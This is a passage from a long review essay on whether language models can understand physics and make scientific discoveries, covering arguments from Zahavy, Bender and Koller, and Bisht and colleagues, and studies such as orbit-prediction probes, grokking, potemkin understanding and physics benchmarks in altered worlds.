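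Bender and Koller limited their claim to training on text alone, and accepted that a model could learn some meaning from other data, such as images. Leading models now train on images too, so the conclusion as it stands doesn't cover them. Agents can also act, so something other than text can contradict them, such as a crash in their code or a negative laboratory result. Feedback only helps a system that uses it, though, and the system in Beel's audit did not question an impossible result.

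The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*, sees a further obstacle in how models learn. ChatGPT identified him as the author of an unpublished essay he wrote in 2012, but could not explain how it recognized him. Lee concludes that models have implicit knowledge, as people do, but acquire almost all of it in training, after which developers freeze the weights. A scientist's hunches improve with every experiment, while an agent has only the notes and results that fit in its working memory. Lee thinks fixing this may require rethinking the type of network behind today's models, so his objection is to their present design.

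The octopus argument gives a good reason to distrust a text-only model's output about things nobody has described. It doesn't apply to a system that can observe and test things for itself, and Harnad sketched such a system in his own proposal.

### Einstein's jump

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a different argument, based on the history of physics. The title comes from a letter in which Einstein drew discovery as a cycle. In this cycle, scientists make an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, then deduce conclusions that they can test against experience.

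Zahavy explains the jump using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. An episode from 1672 shows how the three differ. The astronomer Jean Richer took a pendulum clock from Paris to Cayenne, near the equator, and found that it lost about two and a half minutes a day.

- Deduction applies a rule to a case and gets a result. Pendulums swing more slowly where gravity is weaker, and gravity is weaker in Cayenne, so the clock will run slow there.
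- Induction gets the rule from many cases and their results, for example by timing pendulums in many places where the strength of gravity is known.
- Abduction starts from a surprising result and infers something that would explain it. The clock runs slow in Cayenne, so perhaps gravity is weaker there.

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Heat also slows a pendulum by lengthening it, so Newton had to argue that tropical heat could not account for the whole effect.

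Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. That seems too broad, since models suggest explanations for surprising facts all the time. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports a narrower version of the argument. In it, Zahavy accepts that models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis, but says they cannot invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

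His example is general relativity. In Newton's physics, the extra pull on a heavier pendulum bob exactly cancels its extra resistance to being moved, but the theory gives no reason for the match. In 1907 Einstein realised that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also considered that objects dropped in a closed box accelerating through empty space would seem to fall as they do on Earth. He concluded that, within a small region, gravity and acceleration are equivalent. This equivalence principle made the match a basic fact instead of a coincidence, and Einstein developed most of general relativity from it.

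The argument is then:

1. General relativity needed new axioms, above all the equivalence principle.
2. Induction could not have supplied them, because Newton's theory made almost no errors to learn from.
3. Deduction could not have supplied them either, because deduction starts from axioms.
4. Einstein found them by imagining physical sensations, and language models have no experience of such sensations to draw on.
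5. So language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump.

The premise about errors is easiest to see in the mathematics of learning. Suppose a system adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a theory $f_\theta$ to reduce its squared error on observations $y_i$ made under conditions $x_i$:

$$E(\theta) = \sum_i \bigl(y_i - f_\theta(x_i)\bigr)^2 \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial \theta} = -2\sum_i \bigl(y_i - f_\theta(x_i)\bigr)\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_i)}{\partial \theta}$$

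The second expression, the gradient, gives the direction in which the system changes. Every term in it contains an error, so the gradient is close to zero when the errors are. The one known anomaly in Newtonian gravity was that Mercury's orbit turned 43 arcseconds a century faster than the theory predicted. Mercury circles the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the discrepancy was less than one part in ten million of the angle it covered. Astronomers attributed it to an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, a reasonable guess because the same reasoning had led them to Neptune. Zahavy expects that a system built to reduce error would also have added a planet and not changed its account of space and time.

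Zahavy's remedy is a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what happens next. He thinks a video generator is not enough, since it can show an apple falling only because apples usually fall in videos. The system also needs to act inside the simulation, for instance by cutting the cable of an imaginary lift, and see what happens. He points to Genie, a Google DeepMind model that responds to actions, as an early step. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, rejects the sharp contrast this proposal draws between language models and world models. It treats language models as a special case of world models, with a continuous path from one to the other. If so, Zahavy's remedy would be an extension of today's systems.

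### Testing the claim

A theory that makes no wrong predictions can still have a problem if it conflicts with another theory. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, while Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy partly accepts that such a conflict signals a problem. He says an AI could plausibly notice that Maxwell's equations for light conflict with Newton's absolute time, much as a program finds a bug, but that finding the bug is different from fixing it.

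In *The Coherence Principle*, Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues (2026) quantify this kind of conflict. They count the well-tested rules that a theory breaks without independent justification, call the total $C$, and make the theory's prior probability proportional to $e^{-C}$. By the standards of special relativity, Newton's gravity breaks at least two rules and general relativity breaks none, so general relativity is favoured by $e^2$, or about 7 to 1, before any evidence from Mercury's orbit. By the standards of 1900, though, general relativity breaks four rules, and the odds are about 55 to 1 against it.

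The calculation is about physics, but it weakens Zahavy's premise that Einstein had nothing to learn from. By the time Einstein was looking for a theory of gravity, a clash between theories provided a fairly strong signal. A system rewarded only for predicting measurements would miss that signal, while one rewarded for finding contradictions might not. As the paper acknowledges, its rules were chosen with hindsight. Comparing two finished theories is also far easier than thinking of the second one, so the question of where the new idea comes from remains open.

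Zahavy's answer, imagined bodily experience, is one possibility. Balani and Panda offer Max Planck's work as a counterexample. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with light in fixed amounts, $E = h\nu$, where $\nu$ is the light's frequency and $h$ is a constant. He reached this idea through equations, without imagining any sensation. Balani and Panda also say he had no data to compress, but this is doubtful because he was trying to explain new measurements from Berlin. His case therefore counts against the need for a body but doesn't show that people make such jumps without data.

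They also report that another critic, Zheng-Xin, objects that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. This objection is less convincing, because quantum field theory did not exist in 1915 and Feynman knew which equations he was trying to reach.

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, describes an AI model that was looking at a figure about the lasting effects of gravitational waves. The model proposed that the mathematical structure at the centre of the figure was equivalent to one that cosmologists use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified the match. Farmer calls this identity abduction, the recognition that two separately developed structures are the same. The equivalence principle may be another example. Farmer says that one episode can refute the claim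 that no model can do this, but does not show how often models can. A defender of Zahavy could also reply that both structures were already in the literature, so the model was connecting known ideas.

Balani and Panda think a system gives up a bad rule only when being wrong harms it physically, and that a model with frozen weights suffers no such harm, whatever its size. They cite results in which accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as causal problems got harder, while the spread of the model's output probabilities barely changed. A model whose uncertainty doesn't rise when it starts failing has a real defect, but it doesn't follow that the remedy must be physical. Training already changes a model's weights in response to its errors, and Planck departed from classical physics even though its errors did him no physical harm.

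### Can a model drop its first idea?

Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tested part of the dispute experimentally in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*. They gave language models puzzles with some of the structure missing. The data suggest a natural way to fill the gap, but added constraints rule it out.

Their simplest puzzle has a hidden set of at most three objects between one known input and one known output. The constraints require a way of rearranging the hidden objects that changes something, undoes itself when repeated and preserves the connections to the input and output. A single object can't be rearranged. With two, the object connected to the input has to stay put, so the other has nothing to swap with. The only answer is three objects, one that stays put and two that trade places. The natural guess is a single hidden object, so the solver has to add two more that appear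 nowhere in the data.

Shi and his co-authors tested 14 models on 259 puzzles, most of them larger than this. On the main set, three commercial models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints and the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across all the models, the ruled-out answer appeared once in 13,300 constrained responses.

So some models can reliably abandon a default and construct something that isn't in the data. But the researchers supplied the constraints and the form of the answer, and they leave open whether a model could propose these itself. Their result is compatible with Zahavy's position, since he already accepts that a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity.

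The word "structurally" still lacks support. One discovery can show that a certain kind of imagination was enough, but not that it was necessary. Almost no human scientist has made a jump as large as Einstein's, and nobody infers that the rest are incapable of it. Zahavy would have to show that no amount of training on text and rewards could produce the ability to simulate a physical situation. His evidence on this point includes studies of models that struggled with arithmetic in 2024 and a study of models that predicted orbits without learning the law of gravity, but these are findings about particular models.

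*Position: LLMs can't jump*, the version accepted at the machine learning conference ICML, keeps the phrase "structurally incapable". Zahavy has since written on X that he may be wrong and that scaling current systems could lead to new inventions in physics.

*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls the limit debatable now that laboratories have confirmed some predictions from Google's Co-Scientist. Those confirmations may not meet Zahavy's narrower standard, because a biomedical hypothesis can be new and still use familiar kinds of cause. But if only a new kind of explanation counts as a jump, most good scientists never make one. The boundary is also unclear in mathematics. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) describes four routes to new mathematical ideas and leaves open whether each is abduction.

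Zahavy points out that existing tests mostly don't measure whether a system can invent the terms in which a problem becomes solvable. He hasn't shown that language models cannot do this.

### What the literature leaves out

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue from laboratory practice instead. Their running example is the search for solid electrolytes, materials that could replace the liquid in lithium batteries. The core of their argument is:

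1. Deciding what to try in a laboratory takes knowledge that researchers rarely publish, such as which recipes fail and which measurements mislead.
2. Language models learn mostly from published work, and more of it would leave out the same things.
3. Training on human preferences then pushes models towards the consensus.
4. So larger models and better scaffolds will not be enough to make these systems autonomous scientists.

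Some of the missing knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot fully put it into words. An experienced chemist may see that a curve looks too clean without being able to say why. The rest is knowledge of failure. Several groups may try a material and drop it without any paper mentioning it. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model partly on failed reactions from old laboratory records. The model predicted the conditions for making new compounds more accurately than experienced chemists did. This is good evidence that failures are informative and that a machine can learn from them when someone supplies the records.

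The premise about preferences has a mathematical basis. Developers usually train a model to earn high ratings while penalising it for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour. In the ideal case, the probability of an answer $y$ changes like this:

$$p_{\text{after}}(y) \propto p_{\text{before}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the rating and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a familiar hypothesis and a strange one start out equally likely, the familiar one is rated one point higher, and $\beta$ is 0.5. After training, the familiar one is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely. The model can still suggest the strange one, but it does so less often, and a scaffold that ranks the model's suggestions can't choose an idea the model hasn't suggested. Bisht and colleagues found that twelve models from four companies proposed rather similar hypotheses, as we would expect from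 this, though shared training data could also explain it.

The formula also shows that the narrowing depends on what earns a high rating. Developers could reward ideas for being different or for surviving a test, and those ideas would then be favoured under the same formula.

Bisht and colleagues describe two more challenges. People still choose the problems, and AI draws them towards whatever is easy to measure. They call this the McNamara fallacy, after the US defence secretary associated with judging the Vietnam War by numbers. A program can design a material that conducts ions well, but someone has to decide whether conductivity or ease of manufacture is the real bottleneck. The other challenge is that most benchmarks reward a single correct prediction, while physical results seldom get back to the model that made it. Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, of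 which other researchers had independently made 736 by the time it was published. (That is no failure rate, since one attempt can take months.)

Their title sounds like a claim about what is possible, but the paper is more careful. They exempt mathematics, where a proof checker can find an error within seconds, and they say outright that AI scientists are not impossible. They also list remedies:

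- a public register where AI systems record each hypothesis before testing it, so that the failures remain on record
- annotated videos of laboratory work
- public reviews of research proposals, as examples of scientific judgement
- preference training that preserves a range of answers
- simulators that check a model's ideas during training
- a lasting record of the system's beliefs, which it revises after every result

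A self-driving laboratory can already log its failed runs automatically, so it could build up the record of failure that journals leave out. Tacit skill is harder to record, and videos will capture only part of it. Bisht and colleagues make a good case that publishing more papers and building bigger models will not fill these gaps in the laboratory sciences. Their argument is about how developers build systems now, and it points to specific changes developers could make.

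### The opposing case

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that discovery is a form of compression. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) he described scientists as looking for shorter descriptions of what they observe. One standard way to measure this adds two lengths:

$$\text{total length} = \text{length of the theory} + \text{length of the data, given the theory}$$

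A good theory takes some bits to state but shortens the description of the data by more than that. Language models fit this account closely. With an ideal code, storing a text to which a model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the total loss that pretraining reduces is, apart from the unit, the length of the compressed training text. If discovery is compression, then pretraining is already a search for discoveries, and no new ingredient is needed in principle.

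Schmidhuber also offers an account of curiosity, in which a system should look for data that it is learning to describe more briefly. It should ignore random noise, because its description never gets shorter, and familiar patterns, because their descriptions are already as short as they will get. This is at least a candidate for a mechanical version of research judgement.

Zahavy objects that the route to general relativity made physics more complicated before it made it simpler. Explaining Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet, Vulcan, would have added only a few numbers to the existing theory, while curved spacetime required a new geometry. A system that accepted only immediate gains in compression would have chosen Vulcan. The objection works against that kind of search, but not against using compression to judge finished theories. Compression seems to describe much of what a good theory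 achieves, but not how to find one.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, agree with the critics that human text is not enough. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they point out that a system trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms. To get past Newton, it would have had to form hypotheses, run experiments and revise its principles. They expect future agents to learn mostly this way, over long periods and with rewards from the world instead of from human ratings.

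They give the example of AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. This shows how powerful experience can be when a system can gather it quickly. A laboratory running one synthesis a day would take about 270,000 years to complete a hundred million, and a thousand robots each working at that rate would still take about 270 years. Learning from experience could overcome the lack of grounding, but outside mathematics and computing it will need good simulators or systems that learn much more from each trial.

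Another reply is that scaling has kept working. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working, although Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, and other leading researchers think it will not be enough. This record is a reason to expect further progress, but it cannot show that there is no limit.

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, call the change AI is bringing to science "qualitative rather than incremental". Earlier instruments extended the senses or sped up calculation, while AI systems have begun to propose models, criticise them and revise assumptions. In one demonstration, their system Denario independently identified the hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity free of an unphysical instability.

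But they also write that "we are not yet there", and that language models do not understand concepts as people do. They expect AI to excel at exploring what existing knowledge makes possible, and leave people to create new conceptual frames and recognise which results matter. This is close to Zahavy's distinction between working within a framework and inventing one. The qualitative change they describe is in AI's role in research, and it doesn't require the systems to understand anything.

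### What each argument predicts

John Searle's Chinese Room argument would rule out understanding in every system discussed so far. In 1980, the philosopher imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. By his argument, adding a camera would not help, because its signals would reach the person as more symbols. Zahavy compares language models to the Chinese Room, but the world models he recommends are also programs, so Searle's argument would rule them out too.

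The arguments make very different predictions:

| What the argument covers | Who makes it | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any computer program | Searle | Nothing about performance; a program could answer every what-if question and still not understand | No experimental result |
| Models trained on text alone | Bender and Koller; Zahavy | Failure on things nobody has described, and no new kinds of explanation; models that can see and act should do better | A text-only model that proposes a new explanatory principle absent from its training data |
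| Present training and design | Bisht and colleagues; Lee; Balani and Panda | Slower progress where tests are slow; little gain in originality from size alone; improvement when models learn from failures and from their own experiments | Larger models that become good at independent laboratory research with no other change |

Searle's argument is about a different sense of understanding than the ability to use an explanation, so nothing an AI scientist system does could confirm or refute it. The claim about text can be tested in principle, for example on a model trained only on what people knew in 1911, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed. But the claim is becoming less relevant as developers add images, tools and simulators.

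A single failure by a current system will not show which of the remaining explanations is right. If an agent keeps a refuted hypothesis, the cause could be a lack of physical experience, a shortage of failed experiments in its training data, or frozen weights. Researchers can separate these by changing one at a time. If a model trained on records of failed experiments starts dropping refuted hypotheses, and an otherwise identical model given a better physical simulator instead does not, then the cause was the shortage of failed experiments in the training data.

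## Tests of whether models grasp the laws behind correct answers

A model that gives a right answer may have applied the law behind it or used a memorized pattern that works for familiar cases. Researchers can tell these apart by changing the conditions. For example, a curve fitted to a pendulum's swings on Earth gives the wrong period on the Moon, where the law still holds. Some researchers train a small network from scratch, so that they know exactly what data it has seen. Others test commercial models whose training data they can't inspect, so they have to write questions that no textbook answers.

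### A network that predicted orbits without learning gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Newton later derived those shapes from a law of force that also covers falling objects and the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, would go from predicting orbits, as Kepler did, to learning Newton's law.

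Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, wrote each one as a sequence of positions, and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

A network that had learned gravity would score that well, but so would an excellent curve-fitter. To separate the two, Vafa and colleagues built what they call an inductive-bias probe. Inductive bias is the kind of pattern a learner falls back on when a few examples leave the answer open. A physicist guessing how some new quantity varies along an orbit would assume that it depends on the state of the system, which in Newton's mechanics means the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The probe checks whether the network extrapolates in the same way:

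1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, and calculate it for 100 examples.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on those examples, meaning train it a little further, and record what it predicts for new cases.
3. Repeat this with 100 invented quantities.
4. Check whether the copies treat cases in similar states alike and cases in different states differently.

The orbit network did badly, making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

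Vafa and colleagues then tested gravity directly. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of this force, then ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of predictions. When they gave the program predictions from a simple method that had access to the true states, it found Newton's law every time. For the network, it found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems. Two of them were

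$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad\qquad F \propto \sin\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. The program has to return something, so these formulas probably don't describe anything the network computes. But a network using one law of gravity would not have produced five unrelated ones.

The probe gave a more mixed result for networks trained on Othello moves, like the one in which Kenneth Li and colleagues had found a representation of the board. Vafa and colleagues found that such networks nearly always predict legal moves, but tend to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. Confusing these boards doesn't make a network worse at predicting legal moves. Training on games still helped with new questions about the board. After fine-tuning, a transformer that had trained on games could tell which colour had more discs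 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch. So it had learned a good deal about the board, but not in a form it could reliably use for every task.

### Why the network missed the law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit result to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the training. One problem was that the original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no indication that token 3,000 lies next to token 3,001. It learned only an imprecise map of space, and without accurate distances it could hardly learn a law that depends on them.

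Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. It still didn't learn Newton's law. The remaining problem was how much of the past it could see. In Newton's mechanics, the last two positions are enough to calculate the next one, approximately, over a short time step $\Delta t$:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\vec r_t\,\Delta t^2$$

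Here $M$ is the mass of the sun, and the last term is the effect of gravity. A network given only two positions practically has to compute that term, but a network given a hundred can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

When Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions, they could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force with an $R^2$ of only about 0.9. The ellipse-fitting network also predicted orbits more accurately, because its method is less sensitive to noise. Training that rewards only accurate prediction would therefore favour Kepler's method over Newton's.

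So the original failure doesn't show that transformers can't represent gravity. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the kind of law they wanted the network to learn, and they had to know about force to look for it inside the network. They also simplified the problem and didn't test whether the network would use the force in new tasks, which is what the inductive-bias probe measures.

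Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on commercial language models. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten values were forces. The models mostly filled in the missing values poorly. This is probably the most outdated part of the study, since the models date from 2025 and an agent today could write a program to test formulas against the ten known values.

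### Rules that researchers found inside networks

Small networks can learn a general rule. The best-understood example is from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a very small transformer to add numbers on a 113-hour clock, where 100 plus 50 makes 37. The training data contained 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. At first the network memorised those pairs and got the others wrong. Much later in training, it began to get almost all of the others right.

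Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what had changed. The network had learned to turn each number into a position on a wave and to combine the waves using a rule from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For each possible answer $c$, the network adds up $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ over a few frequencies $w$, a method nobody had programmed into it. The total is highest when $c$ is the right answer, because all the cosines peak there.

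This shows that a network trained on examples can do more than memorise them, but it took favourable conditions. There were only 12,769 possible questions, every answer in the training data was right, and the training penalised large weights, which over time favoured the compact rule over the memorised list. Scientific datasets rarely cover so few possible questions or contain only correct answers.

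A network can also learn things that people don't yet know. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns linked to its choice of moves. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human play. Four grandmasters then tried some chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the patterns, and tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles.

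The study had only four players, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. It is still one of the closest things to a real case of a machine transferring understanding to human experts, which Krenn and colleagues proposed as a sign that the machine understands. But AlphaZero did not explain the ideas to the grandmasters, who had to work them out from examples the researchers chose after finding the patterns.

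### Stating a concept and using it

Unlike these networks, language models can also state a rule in words. When a student defines a concept correctly, a teacher can usually assume the student can use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this assumption works because people misunderstand things in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define it incorrectly and also write incorrect haikus. If a model can go wrong in ways that people don't, its correct definition is much weaker evidence that it can use the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call the resulting illusion of understanding "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

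They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts that a model had defined correctly, they then measured how often it failed to use them:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
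| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate looks worse than it is, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that random guessing would score 1. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

The researchers also asked models to judge examples that the same models had produced. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its own examples about a third of the time. The rate was only about 2% for the most consistent models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which developers had trained to reason step by step. But DeepSeek-R1 was no better overall than the other models at using the concepts it had defined.

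The weak point of the study is its comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, but they support this with examples of the mistakes and no human scores. The examples are convincing for rhymes but less so for psychology, where the models had to judge whether Reddit posts showed biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Plenty of people can define that fallacy and still disagree about whether a particular post shows it.

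These failure rates describe models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are not reliable estimates for current ones. But an exam designed for people is still a doubtful test of a model unless the model tends to fail in the same ways people do.

### Physics in invented worlds

More recent models show a similar gap in physics. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three worlds whose laws differ from the real ones, so the models couldn't simply recall real physics.

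Each trial has four steps. The model gets ten or twelve observations in everyday language and infers rules that explain them. It then rewrites the rules precisely enough for someone else to apply, uses them to predict what will happen in new situations, and reviews its work for mistakes. Every step takes place in a new session, and the model sees only the text it produced in earlier steps. To pass, it must get the first three steps entirely right. In the first two worlds, its set of rules must also be short and well organised.

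| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force produces speed, not acceleration ($F = mv$) | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Everything measurable shrinks by 1% a second | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

In the first world, a block moves at full speed the instant someone pushes it and stops the instant the push ends. Gemini 3.1 Pro reverted to the real law, $F = ma$, in four of its five trials. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five, but failed three because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. If only the physics had counted, nine of the 15 trials would have passed.

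Aristotle's mechanics is harder in a different way, because it appears many times in models' training data as an example of a mistake. In some failed trials, models used modern ideas such as density under another name. Other failures may be due more to the marking than to the models. Claude Opus 4.7 failed one trial for predicting how a feather would fall in an airless chamber, when the Aristotelian answer is that no such chamber can exist. It isn't obvious that anyone would infer this from everyday observations.

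The third world had the most revealing errors. A pendulum's swing, the temperature of a sealed cup, the speed of a spinning top and the size of an orbit all shrink at the same rate, so a quantity that starts at $x_0$ is $x_0 \times 0.99^t$ after $t$ seconds. No model ever predicted a change in the wrong direction, but 23 of the 60 numerical predictions were the wrong size. Most often, the model had assumed that energy was what decayed and had worked backwards from there. A weight bouncing on a spring shows how much difference this makes. If it starts with a swing of 10 cm, the law of this world leaves 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. The spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so if the energy shrank by 1% a second, the swing would be

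$$10 \times \sqrt{0.99^{100}} \approx 6.05 \text{ cm}$$

A model that makes this mistake has described the new world correctly and then calculated with the old one.

But the score of zero makes the models look worse than they were, because they got 62% of the individual numbers right. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would get all four numbers in a trial right only about 15% of the time, even without the other requirements.

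The models did poorly at the review step in every world. In 22 of the 30 trials that contained a physics mistake, the model reported that there was none. At that rate, an AI scientist system that relies on its base model to check its own reasoning would miss most of its physics mistakes. But five trials per model in each world is a small sample, and developers have since released stronger models than all three.

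### Physics problems and faulty marking

Many of the low scores on ordinary physics tests that used to look like further evidence that models don't understand physics were wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists, mostly from Yale, recheck six widely used benchmarks. From four of them, the team collected 250 questions on which the original grading had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, as wrong. The physicists attributed 143 of these failures to the question or its reference answer, 95 to a grader that had rejected a correct answer, and only 12 to physics errors by the model.

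One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form $\sqrt{6}P/18$. On CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems, one model's score rose from 32% to 88% after experts replaced reference answers and repaired or dropped faulty questions, though they reviewed only 56 of the 70 problems.

The figure of 12 is a minimum, because when a question was faulty, the experts recorded only the fault, even if the model had also made a mistake. Still, the old scores don't prove that models can't do physics, since most of the answers marked wrong were due to errors in the tests.

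In one of the remaining mistakes, the model used a correct law outside the conditions where it holds. The problem involved a projectile that explodes in flight. The fragments' centre of mass keeps to the original path while all of them are in the air. In all four attempts, the model applied this rule to the fragments' landing points, even though they could land at different times.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring field would need much longer. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved 49 of them with web access and 46 without, for under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers initially seemed wrong, but the errors were in the experts'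 solutions.

Most of these problems require the solver to adapt a known method to a new case, so they test whether a model can apply physics under changed conditions. In one, the solver must redo a published five-dimensional calculation in four dimensions, where the equations are different. Agents using two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the paper and copied the five-dimensional formulas. GPT-6 Astra adapted them correctly.

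Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once in each condition, and they can't rule out leakage, because some contributors used AI tools to work out their solutions. The good results without web access also suggest that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. But memory alone wouldn't have produced the new answers, and human physicists look up the same formulas.

### Finding a law that nobody has pointed out

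All of these tests give the language model the question. Passing shows that a model can apply a law to new conditions, but not that it would have found the law unaided or thought to look for one. Chandra and colleagues make the same point about their own field, where a calculation with a definite answer comes after someone has built a theory and decided what question to answer with it.

With web access, GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. This problem reverses the task in the others, giving a curve and asking for the equation that produced it. That is closer to discovery, but the prompt was slightly imprecise and the solution doesn't strictly follow some of its terms, so a single failure is weak evidence.

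Newer benchmarks test discovery more directly. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), an agent runs a limited number of rounds of experiments in a simulated world, then must explain the hidden law in words and write it as a program. *SciGame* (2026) pairs real relations with altered ones to test whether agents follow the evidence when it contradicts a familiar law. In both benchmarks, the agent knows there is a law to find.

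*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) removes that hint as well. Language models move objects around and build tools in simulated worlds with altered laws, without being asked to investigate anything. Only one of twelve models made any discoveries. This could mean that the other eleven can't find laws, or that they don't start investigations unless asked, which would be unsurprising in systems trained to do what people request. Running the same models in the same worlds with one added instruction to look for unusual laws would help distinguish these explanations. If the models then succeeded, their earlier failure came from not starting an investigation, which a scaffold could partly fix.

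Open problems fall between these extremes because people have chosen the question but nobody knows the answer. Ansari and colleagues tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics without fully solving any of them. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, and GPT-6 Astra solved 14.0% of them on average, according to the benchmark's judging. It scored 98% on the specialists' 50 problems, but specialists had already solved all of those.

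## Studies of how research agents reason, step by step

An answer key can show that an agent identified a chemical correctly, but not whether it tested its idea or guessed. The trace of the run is better evidence of how the agent reached its answer.

### Twenty-five thousand runs

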